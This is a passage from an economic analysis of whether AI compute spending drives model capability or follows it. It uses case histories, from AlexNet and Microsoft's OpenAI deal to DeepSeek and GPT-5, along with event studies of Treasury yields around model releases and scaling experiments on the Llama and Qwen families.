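where w stands for everything else that moves spending. If the random terms follow the usual bell curve, a suitable choice of δ and of the variance of w makes the second model fit exactly as well as the first. For example, if θ is 1 and both S and e have a variance of 1, the opposite model with δ at 0.5 describes the same data. More observations of the same kind won't help, even though growth varies in every period.

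The economist Herbert Simon proposed looking for an experiment, either a deliberate one or a natural one, in which an outside event changes one variable for unrelated reasons. Suppose lenders become erratic, so that the variance of spending growth rises from 1 to 4 while nothing else changes. The two models then give different results:

| | Before | After, if spending drives capability | After, if capability drives spending |
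|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of capability growth | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Slope of capability on spending | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Slope of spending on capability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A forecaster can tell which way the causation runs from a change in growth if she knows that the change began with spending. If spending drives capability, capability changes too, and each unit of spending has the same effect as before. If capability drives spending, only spending changes. Hoover notes that knowing where the change began requires some evidence from outside the statistics, from history or from the way institutions work.

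The obvious changes in AI don't meet that condition. The supply of new AI chips surged in 2023, but ChatGPT had just shown investors what the technology could do, so the surge may have been a response to progress in capability. Capability began to improve faster in 2024, at about the time laboratories learned to train reasoning models. This new method could have changed both capability and how much firms were willing to spend.

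Assumptions about how the industry works can sometimes replace an experiment. A forecaster might assume that capex can't respond to a new model within the same quarter, because firms need time to order and install equipment. Any movement the two share within a quarter must then come from spending or from something that affects both. Sims at first thought it unimportant which variable was assumed to move first within a period, but he accepted critics' point that his results depended on it. In AI, the assumption is reasonable for a data centre but not for rented chips. It also fails if funders saw the model before its release and had already ordered the equipment.

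Knowing how developers train models gives firmer evidence that compute improves capability. Whitfill and colleagues checked the Llama and Qwen model families, whose developers had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. Longer time horizons can't have caused the larger training runs there, because the developers chose the size of each run. A doubling of training compute was associated with a time horizon about 37% longer. Most of those horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

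This is good evidence that training compute raises capability when methods stay the same. It doesn't cover the discovery of new methods, how a laboratory would reorganise its research after losing half its chips, or how much funders would cut spending if models stopped improving. To estimate the last of these, a forecaster has to find out why firms committed money when they did and what they knew about their own models at the time.

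## Case histories of spending and breakthroughs

Emails, building permits and company forecasts from the time sometimes show why a firm signed a contract in a particular month, or at least establish the order of events at one step between spending and capability. A trend line can't show why the firm signed. A single case can therefore rule out an explanation that fits the yearly totals.

### What one case can rule out

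Political scientists call this method process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, classifies evidence by how it affects a hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to remain viable, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test does confirm it, though failing weakens it only slightly. Evidence that can both confirm and eliminate a hypothesis is rare, and evidence that can do neither is called a "straw in the wind".

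Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton. Only a member of the household could have put the curry in the dish, so the dish is smoking-gun evidence that the plot began in the house. The stranger whom everyone suspects fails a hoop test.

If firms buy compute because AI models have impressed them, the people who approved a purchase must have known about an impressive model beforehand. That requirement is a hoop test for the hypothesis, and an email in which they give that model as their reason would be a smoking gun. If new compute instead produced a breakthrough, the developer must have had the chips before training ended.

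A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends treating the strength of a test as a matter of degree, with the help of Bayes's rule:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

In a hoop test, a piece of evidence might turn up 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by only 1.6, but looking for it and not finding it cuts them to an eighth. If the figures were 30% and 2% instead, finding the evidence would multiply the odds by 15, and not finding it would lower them by less than a third.

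The addendum also warns that rival explanations can both be true. Spending and capability can each drive the other, so proof that a model attracted money does not count against the view that the money then paid for a better model.

### AlexNet and the gamers' chips

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers had trained AlexNet for five to six days on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers for about $500 each.

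This case contradicts the claim that a large investment in AI has to come before a breakthrough, since $1,000 of hardware was enough. The large sums came afterwards. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013 for a reported $44 million.

The weaker claim that cheap computing power had to exist first still holds. Gamers had paid for the development of fast graphics chips, and Nvidia had spent years on CUDA, software that lets programmers use those chips for other calculations. The computing power was therefore available before AI capability advanced, and investment in computing power for AI followed that advance.

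The main rival explanation for AlexNet's success is data. The Toronto group's network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection other researchers first published in 2009. The group was not the only one with suitable hardware, since Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards. Forecasters can't tell from this case how much credit belongs to chips, data or method, and it's a poor guide to a period in which a leading model needs 100,000 chips.

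### What Microsoft's executives had seen in 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July, and GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Judging by the dates, GPT-2 attracted the investment and the investment paid for GPT-3. Unusually, some of Microsoft's internal correspondence is also public, because the US Department of Justice released a heavily redacted email thread in its antitrust case against Google.

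On 12 June 2019, 40 days before Microsoft announced the deal, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. Quartz reports that Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" at first, but became "very, very worried" once he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. According to The Decoder, he wrote that Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good", and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in machine learning. *Thoughts on OpenAI* by Nadella and Scott (2019) shows that Nadella forwarded the message to the finance chief the same day because it explained "why I want us to do this".

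Scott's explanation is close to conclusive evidence that capability attracts spending, because he was a decision-maker and gave his reason privately, before the deal, to the person in charge of the money. But he was worried mostly about Google's capability, so an analyst who matched the investment to the latest OpenAI release would have attributed it to the wrong model.

The emails also bear on whether spending leads to progress. Scott wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, because its infrastructure was inadequate. He was struck by how the ambitions of OpenAI and Google's laboratories were shaping "everything from datacenter design to compute silicon". Nadella added that Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Both men evidently believed that better hardware would produce better models. That belief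 was a reason to spend, but it is not evidence that spending works.

GPT-3 passes the hoop test for that second link. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and OpenAI trained it on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have trained it without Microsoft. OpenAI had used Google's cloud before, and another investor might have paid for something similar a few months later.

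Microsoft's investment also has a commercial explanation. OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, so some of the billion dollars would return as revenue. News reports such as Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* and Confino (2024) in *Fortune* emphasize fear of Google. They may be right, but government lawyers chose which emails to use to prove Google's dominance, and messages about the cloud business would have been much less useful for that purpose.

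### ChatGPT and the year of flat spending

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Combined capital expenditure at the five big technology companies stayed flat in 2023 and then rose by half in 2024. It looks as though ChatGPT impressed executives, who then needed a year to act, but the companies' individual figures fit this explanation less well.

Wachter and Wachter report that capital expenditure (capex) in fiscal 2023 rose from $24 billion to $28 billion at Microsoft and from $5 billion to $9 billion at Oracle. ChatGPT launched five months into Microsoft's fiscal year and halfway through Oracle's, so some of the extra spending came before it. Oracle's capex fell to $7 billion in its first full fiscal year after the launch. Amazon accounted for $30 billion and Alphabet for $21 billion of the $76 billion that the five companies added in 2024.

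In February 2023, two months after the launch, Meta lowered its capex forecast for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. It said it was building less while it moved to a new data-centre design that could handle both AI and other work. Part of that year's flat spending was therefore a pause to prepare for AI, which a forecaster who saw only the total might have mistaken for a lack of interest.

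Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, 54 days after ChatGPT came out, but the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were already in advanced talks. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, on what Epoch AI describes as a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 A100 chips. Bill Gates later wrote that in September he had watched an OpenAI model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on an advanced school biology exam.

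In this partnership, a large cluster came first, followed by an unreleased model, talks about more money, and then ChatGPT, which outsiders treat as the start of the boom. ChatGPT could not have prompted Microsoft to start negotiating, because the talks began before its release. It could still have made the final sum larger.

Alphabet's spending is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence. The company announced its own capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but its capital spending barely rose between 2022 and 2023, from $31 billion to $32 billion, then reached $53 billion in 2024. The timing suggests that evidence of demand, or fear of a rival, affected its budget more than the capability itself did. A chip shortage in 2023 could also explain some of the delay, and annual totals don't separate the two effects.

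### Two clusters of similar size

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, bought its hardware before it had a leading model. It announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, and in early September Musk reported that its Colossus data centre was running after 122 days of work. Epoch AI puts the cluster at more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost around $3 billion at $30,000 each. The same analysis says that xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud for its next model, Grok 3, and then acquired the computing power itself to move faster.

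Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025, five and a half months after Musk's announcement, and briefly led Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. The company had committed to buying the hardware, ordered it and received it before it had a model this capable. This rules out the idea that a laboratory needs a successful model of its own to pay for its compute.

Other laboratories' success may still have persuaded xAI's backers, who by the spring of 2024 had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and knew Musk's record. Spending came before progress in capability at xAI itself, but across the industry the $6 billion looks like a response to OpenAI's models.

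Meta had hardware similar to xAI's but got a different result. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in October 2024 that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s. Meta released the first two on 5 April 2025, less than seven weeks after Grok 3, and they were poorly received. Developers found them worse than they had expected from Meta's scores, and the version Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena was not the one it released. A cluster of that size was evidently not enough to produce a leading model, although xAI could hardly have trained Grok 3 without one.

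Meta raised its spending forecast after its models disappointed, which suggests that disappointing models don't lead directly to smaller budgets. On 30 April it raised its capex forecast for 2025 from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, citing additional data centres for AI and more expensive hardware. It spent $72 billion that year, and Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $135 billion for 2026.

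However, Meta had already planned much of the 2025 increase. It spent $39 billion in 2024, so its January forecast implied a rise of about $24 billion before anyone outside the company had tried Llama 4. Only the remaining $9 billion or so can be a reaction to the release, and part of that reflects higher prices. The forecast for 2026 is stronger evidence, since Meta made it well after Llama 4 disappointed and could have planned to spend much less.

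Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about a year after its predecessor, Llama 4. That is long enough for newly bought chips to have contributed to the model, and perhaps for data centres already under construction, but too short for the largest projects. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre, with a planned capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030.

New staff and methods are also a strong alternative to hardware as an explanation for the new model. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from its rivals with very large pay packages. Muse Spark was the first model developed under Wang. Meta changed its people and methods while it was adding chips, so nobody outside the company can say how Wang's team would have done with the old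 hardware.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier experiments.

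Epoch AI considers the saving impressive but not very unusual, because the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance was already falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about two years. V3 came only five months after the Llama model, so DeepSeek beat the trend on this comparison, unless Meta's model was already less efficient than the best of its time.

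On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Many investors seem to have concluded that laboratories would need fewer chips. The technical report with V3's training cost had already been public for a month, so the date of the fall is a poor guide to when the capability appeared or when the news came out.

The investors' hypothesis implies that firms would cut their orders. Higher capex in 2025 isn't quite enough to refute it, because some of the money was already committed. For example, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, applied for a permit for the site's power plant about five months before the project's public announcement in January 2025, and ordered ten turbines in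 December. Construction in the spring of 2025 would therefore have gone ahead regardless of what anyone thought of DeepSeek.

Later decisions are more informative. Crusoe bought another 19 turbines in June 2025. The technology companies also spent far more than they had forecast around the time of the fall:

| Company | Capex forecast for 2025, $ billion | Date of forecast | Actual, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
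| Meta | 60–65 | 24 January | 72 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 4 February | 91 |
| Amazon | About 105 | 6 February | 132 |

Overall spending did not fall as predicted. Together, the firms exceeded their capex plans by roughly a fifth, more than small differences in how they define capex can explain. Firms that knew about DeepSeek decided to buy more hardware, and Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July.

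The totals don't show whether DeepSeek raised spending. Nadella argued at the time that cheaper AI would increase demand, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, and the totals are consistent with his view. They're equally consistent with DeepSeek having reduced orders by a tenth while something else, such as the growing use of reasoning models, increased them by a third. It's also hard to separate a release's effect on a single day's prices from the effect of other news, which is why economists prefer to pool many releases.

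Capability came first in this case if the chain starts with V3, but DeepSeek had made its own investment earlier. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had assembled about 10,000 A100 chips by 2021, partly for trading. DeepSeek's researchers learned to economise while they had a large stock of hardware, which the $5.6 million figure excludes.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

A better model does not always need a larger training run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier generation, from GPT-1 onwards, had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before.

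Developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions. Most developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on the first stage than on the second. Around September 2024, they found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

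Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling spending on pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling spending on post-training would add $4 million. Alternatively, the new techniques let the developer cut pre-training to $20 million for the same overall performance, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. The figures are rough, and the saving varies with the benchmark.

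OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes this would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company had under competitive pressure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster". By his account, a rival's capability changed how OpenAI used its compute, without necessarily changing how much it bought.

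Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Both figures come from projections reported in the press, and the 2024 figure also depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread the cost of its research hardware over several years. Most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

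GPT-5 therefore contradicts the claim that a better model requires a bigger final training run. It is consistent with the claim that a better model requires more compute somewhere in the laboratory, but it gives that claim only weak support. Almost any OpenAI model of 2025 would have come after a rise in the company's R&D compute, and outsiders don't know how much of that compute went into the experiments behind GPT-5.

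GPT-4.5 was also not clear evidence that larger runs had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored on or above that trend. If the estimate is right, OpenAI got the improvement the trend predicted and was disappointed because another use of the same money had become much better.

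In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction seems to have come true, though the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra a year later, its researcher Aidan Clark called it OpenAI's largest training run, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the run cost $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. Epoch AI had guessed slightly under $500 million for GPT-4.5. Clark also believed that the jump in capability was larger than the previous one, but OpenAI credits both reinforcement learning and the bigger run.

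### The spending that people forget

These cases are all famous, most of them because a model succeeded. Writers who start from a success and look backwards will nearly always find spending, because every serious laboratory has spent heavily. They are much less likely to look into a laboratory that bought the chips and produced nothing memorable.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s before it had a leading model. Events at xAI followed the same order a year later. In March 2024, Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff left for Microsoft, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Its models had come close to GPT-4 without overtaking it, so the money did buy capability, but Inflection is not usually cited as proof that spending leads to breakthroughs.

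Successful companies can also spend heavily on a model that fails. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in April 2025 and then postponed the release. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 and didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. The spending wasn't a complete loss, because Meta used Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

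Behemoth is part of a wider pattern in which the largest training runs often did not produce the best models. Training compute for the very largest models was growing about fivefold a year, or roughly 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A history that covers only the best models therefore omits much of the spending.

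The omission matters because the same successes can fit opposite conclusions. Imagine that eight leading models appear over some period, and that six of them come from laboratories that had spent heavily. There are 30 heavy spenders in all. How much the spending helped depends on how many laboratories spent little, a number that no history of the eight models contains:

| Laboratories | Number | Leading models | Success rate |
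|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Light spenders, if there are many | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Light spenders, if there are few | 10 | 2 | 20% |

If there were 100 light spenders, heavy spending is associated with a tenfold better chance of success, but if there were only ten, it makes no difference. Adding other famous models from the same period wouldn't help determine which number is right.

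A fairer sample would select laboratories by the money committed to them. A researcher could list every laboratory that raised more than $1 billion in 2023 and 2024, record what each expected to achieve, and follow them all for three years, including those that closed or were sold. The list would be short and would include both xAI and Inflection.

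## How markets and funders react to new models

In several of these cases an impressive model seems to have brought in money, but each case also has another explanation. Economists handle this problem with event studies, which compare prices or spending just before and after dated events with an estimate of what would have happened without them. They pool many similar events so that other influences tend to average out. The same method can test whether better AI models attract investment.

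### Measuring a reaction

The researcher first lists the dates, ideally before she has looked at any prices. Around each date she picks a window of days, estimates how the price would have moved anyway, and subtracts this from the actual movement. For a company's shares, the estimate usually comes from the stock market as a whole:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M).

A share's abnormal return is R − (a + bM), where R is the return on the share and M is the return on the market. An analyst estimates a and b from a period before the event. Suppose a chipmaker's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, so b is 1.5 and a is zero. If the market rises 2% in the week of a release and the shares rise 7%, the market accounts for 3% and the abnormal return is 4%.

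Shares often move 4% for no obvious reason, so the researcher repeats the calculation on thousands of sets of randomly chosen "placebo" dates. If fewer than 5% of those sets give an average movement at least as extreme as the one around the real release dates, she can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the releases made no difference.

*Analyzing NVIDIA’s Stock Market Reaction Following the Launch of ChatGPT* (2025) applies the method to one event and finds that the launch lifted Nvidia's shares in the short term, but that competition and doubts about lasting demand for computing power later held them back. With only one event, the effects of unrelated news can't average out. This would be a serious problem for a study of GPT-4 alone, because OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and price movements around that date could easily reflect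 the banking crisis.

### Bond yields around 30 releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) pool far more releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these labs because each had a model in Chatbot Arena's top ten in more than 60% of the rankings they checked.

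They study US government bonds, or Treasuries. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. If a bond makes a single payment in ten years, a fall in its yield from 4% to 3.9% means its price has risen by about 1%. A Treasury pays a fixed sum however well AI companies do, so its price mainly reflects how much investors value receiving money in the future. If AI news changes that price, investors presumably expect AI to affect the whole economy.

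On average, Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point from their level 30 trading days before a model release, and they stayed lower for about 30 trading days after it. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

The windows overlap heavily, because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. Simple averages would count the same day's movement several times, so for their main results Andrews and Farboodi use a regression:

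Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + error.

Δy(t) is the change in yield on day t. The sum has one term for each release whose window includes that day, and j is the number of trading days since the release. Friday 14 November 2025, for example, came two trading days after GPT-5.1, one before Grok 4.1 and two before Gemini 3 Pro. With windows of 15 trading days on each side, the equation for that day is

Δy = α(2) + α(−1) + α(−2) + error.

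Adding up the α's across the window gives the total movement around a typical release. This treats all releases as having the same effect, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is imperfect.

To test significance, they draw 5,000 sets of placebo dates, keeping the real number of releases in each year. This permutation test assumes that labs are equally likely to release a model on any trading day in a given year, which is wrong if labs rush to answer one another's releases. They therefore add a time-shift test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test allows releases to cluster, but it assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period, and it can't use releases after 7 July 2025.

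They also divide the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. If the median forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of a release, they label the release "faster", and if it moved later, "slower". The table gives p-values after a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once:

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
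|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster (17 dates) | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower (13 dates) | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is moderate and depends on the window. The result is significant at the 5% level only on the permutation test with the shorter window. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of each test's two p-values to get a single p-value per test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

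The faster releases give a stronger result, with 0.014 and 0.06 by the same rule. Unrelated news is less likely to explain this result, since it would have had to coincide with the forecast changes as well as the release dates. But Metaculus forecasters and bond investors read the same news, so it could have moved both. Releases a day or two apart, like Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also have nearly the same forecast changes and bond movements, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

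Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates, and yields still fell around the remaining faster releases, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. The result also held at long maturities when they drew placebo dates only from central-bank meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences. It weakened when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek. They report that Daniel Björkegren, who built on their work, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If yields respond to the pace of AI progress, it isn't obvious why openness should reverse the response.

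### What changed from the first version

A year earlier, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) had averaged yields around 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points, and the p-value for ten-year Treasuries was 0.032 on a single permutation test. That version concluded that new models had made investors expect slower growth, think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. The revision presents this as one of several possible interpretations.

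Eleven of the 15 original dates are also in the new sample, so the revision is only partly a fresh test. The 2025 releases are all new, and yields also fell around the faster ones, but there are too few for a precise estimate.

Some dates also changed. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from March to May 2024, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from its full release in December 2024 to its preview in September. In both cases, the window of 15 trading days on each side of the old date doesn't overlap with the window around the new one, so changing the date means measuring the bond market over a different period.

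One result in the first version makes the findings harder to interpret. If releases bring more news about AI than ordinary days do, yields should move more than usual around them, whether up or down. Andrews and Farboodi found that the movements were ordinary in size (p = 0.341 for ten-year Treasuries) and unusual only in direction. They wrote that they had expected the opposite pattern.

### What lower yields say about investment

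In the simplest economic model, good news about AI should raise yields. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or think AI may kill everyone. Lower yields would therefore mean that investors expected slower growth or thought such extreme outcomes less likely. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points, which Andrews and Farboodi concede may seem surprisingly large.

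They discuss three other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders and leave bondholders expecting to be poorer, so they save more. The gains may go to rich households, which save much of any extra wealth. Or faster growth may make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't respond. They say their data can't settle which explanation is right, but conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

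None of these explanations depends on anyone ordering more chips. If good news about AI makes firms want to invest more, they compete for funds and push real interest rates up, but Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell. Investment could still have risen if something else lowered yields by more than the competition for funds raised them, though the bond data provide no independent evidence that investment rose.

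Cheaper borrowing also saves too little to explain much spending. If the five large technology companies borrowed the whole $31.8 billion gap between their latest quarterly spending and the cash from their operations, an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save them about $32 million a year.

Companies' spending suggests different beliefs. Wachter and Wachter argue that the big technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capex, so managers must expect a great deal from AI. A forecaster who predicted capex from the simplest reading of the bond yields would have expected restraint in 2025, but capex rose 69%.

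Nvidia's share price should track demand for compute more closely, because several leading laboratories use its chips. Andrews and Farboodi ran the same test on Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Apart from short stretches early in the window, both moved about as much around releases, even the faster ones, as they did around placebo dates. The short-term gain after ChatGPT doesn't seem typical.

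But this test could easily have missed a real effect. If Nvidia's shares typically move 3% a day, their movement over 61 trading days has a standard deviation of about 23%. Averaging over 30 independent windows would reduce that to about 4.3%, so the average reaction would have to be more than 8% to be distinguishable from chance. Because the windows overlap, the threshold is probably higher. The test would probably miss an average gain of 5%, which would be worth a lot to shareholders.

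### From prices to orders

Even a clear rise in Nvidia's share price would not show that anyone had ordered more chips. Investors might expect Nvidia to charge more for the same number of chips, or to sell more several years later. They might also be learning about orders customers had already placed.

Funders may act well before a release, as Microsoft did when it discussed more funding for OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. An event study centered on the release date would miss such early decisions. A longer window would catch more of them but also include more unrelated news.

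Share prices can also fall much faster than orders. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites a headline that puts Anthropic's planned buildout at $518 billion, largely under deals the company can't cancel. If its next model disappointed, AI shares could fall the same day, but most of the chips would still arrive. A good model could lead to new contracts fairly quickly, so orders probably respond faster to success than to failure. An event study that averaged the responses to good and disappointing models would hide this difference.

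Laboratories also choose when to release their models. A laboratory may bring a release forward if it expects a rival's launch. One that is about to raise money has a reason to announce something impressive first. In that case, funding would rise soon after the release even if investors had already agreed to provide it.

New models are often released close together, so it is hard to attribute a reaction to any one of them. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 to the benchmark scores of DeepSeek's R1. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash three trading days later, and OpenAI released o3-mini the day after that. The fall therefore lies within the period over which reactions to both later releases are measured, although neither company caused it.

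### A test on spending itself

A more direct test would replace prices with firms' own plans. For firm f in quarter q, a researcher could estimate

r(f,q) = a + b × s(q) + c × x(f,q) + error.

The variable r is the percentage by which the firm revises its capex forecast for a given year, and s is how far the models released since its last report beat forecasters' predictions. The last term, x, covers other news, such as the firm's revenue, chip prices and late deliveries. The coefficient b is the change in planned spending that goes with each extra point of surprise. She would also have to adjust for accounting changes, or Microsoft's longer lease terms would look like a reaction to a disappointing model.

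The 30 dates fall in only 11 quarters. Five companies would provide 55 revisions, but all five saw the same models, so there are only 11 different values of s. Each revision also combines the effects of many events. For example, Meta raised the midpoint of its planned capex for the year by 9% between 24 January and 30 April 2025. In those 14 weeks, its rivals released models on seven of Andrews and Farboodi's dates, Nvidia's shares crashed over DeepSeek, and Meta's own Llama 4 disappointed developers.

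Comparing firms would help, because a firm might respond more strongly to a model that competes with its own products or to one built by a laboratory it funds. The researcher could measure each firm's surprise separately and check whether the most exposed firms revised their plans most. To establish when the news reached each firm, she would need to know when its executives first tried the model, which might be months before customers did.

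Chip orders would be better still, because customers can place them in any week and suppliers record the dates. She would need data on orders, including cancellations, rather than deliveries. During a shortage, deliveries depend on what suppliers can make, so a surge in demand might not show up in them until the following year.

Laboratories also depend on private funders, whose decisions don't appear in capex forecasts or share prices. A working paper by Chan (2026), *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*, discusses benchmarks and the financing of AI. To measure how funders respond to better scores, a researcher would need to know when each investor agreed to invest, since the public announcement can come months later. She would also need data on failed funding rounds, because successful rounds alone can't show whether good scores helped.

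## Experiments and outside shocks that change compute

Event studies test whether better models attract money, but testing whether more compute makes better models requires cases where compute changed for some reason other than AI progress. Developers sometimes create such cases by training several models with the same method and different amounts of compute. Government actions and accidents can also change compute, but then researchers have to work out how big the change was and what else changed with it.

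### Varying compute while the method stays the same

Whitfill and colleagues compared models within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which comes close to a controlled experiment. Their forecasts require the elasticity in their model to be constant. If it is, each family's models should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on log scales, and the lines for different families should have the same slope.

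For Llama they used METR's own tasks, though they tested the models less carefully than METR normally does. Together with the horizons they estimated from benchmark scores, this gave 30 data points, to which they fitted

log Y = m + γ × log C,

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, m is a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, and γ is a single slope that all of them share. Once the constants had absorbed the differences between groups, the shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906).

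The levelling-off among the largest models may come from how Meta trained Llama. It used the same text for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, whereas a developer trying to use compute efficiently would have given the larger models more text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a published formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, to estimate the least compute needed to match each model's performance with the best mix of size and data. With these estimates, R² rose to 0.949.

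Some flattening remained, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better still (R² of 0.972). Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers "only 2 model scale-ups". The sample is smaller than it looks from the 30 points, because the same model can appear once for each benchmark. A high R² is also easy to get when compute varies about ten-thousandfold, as it does here.

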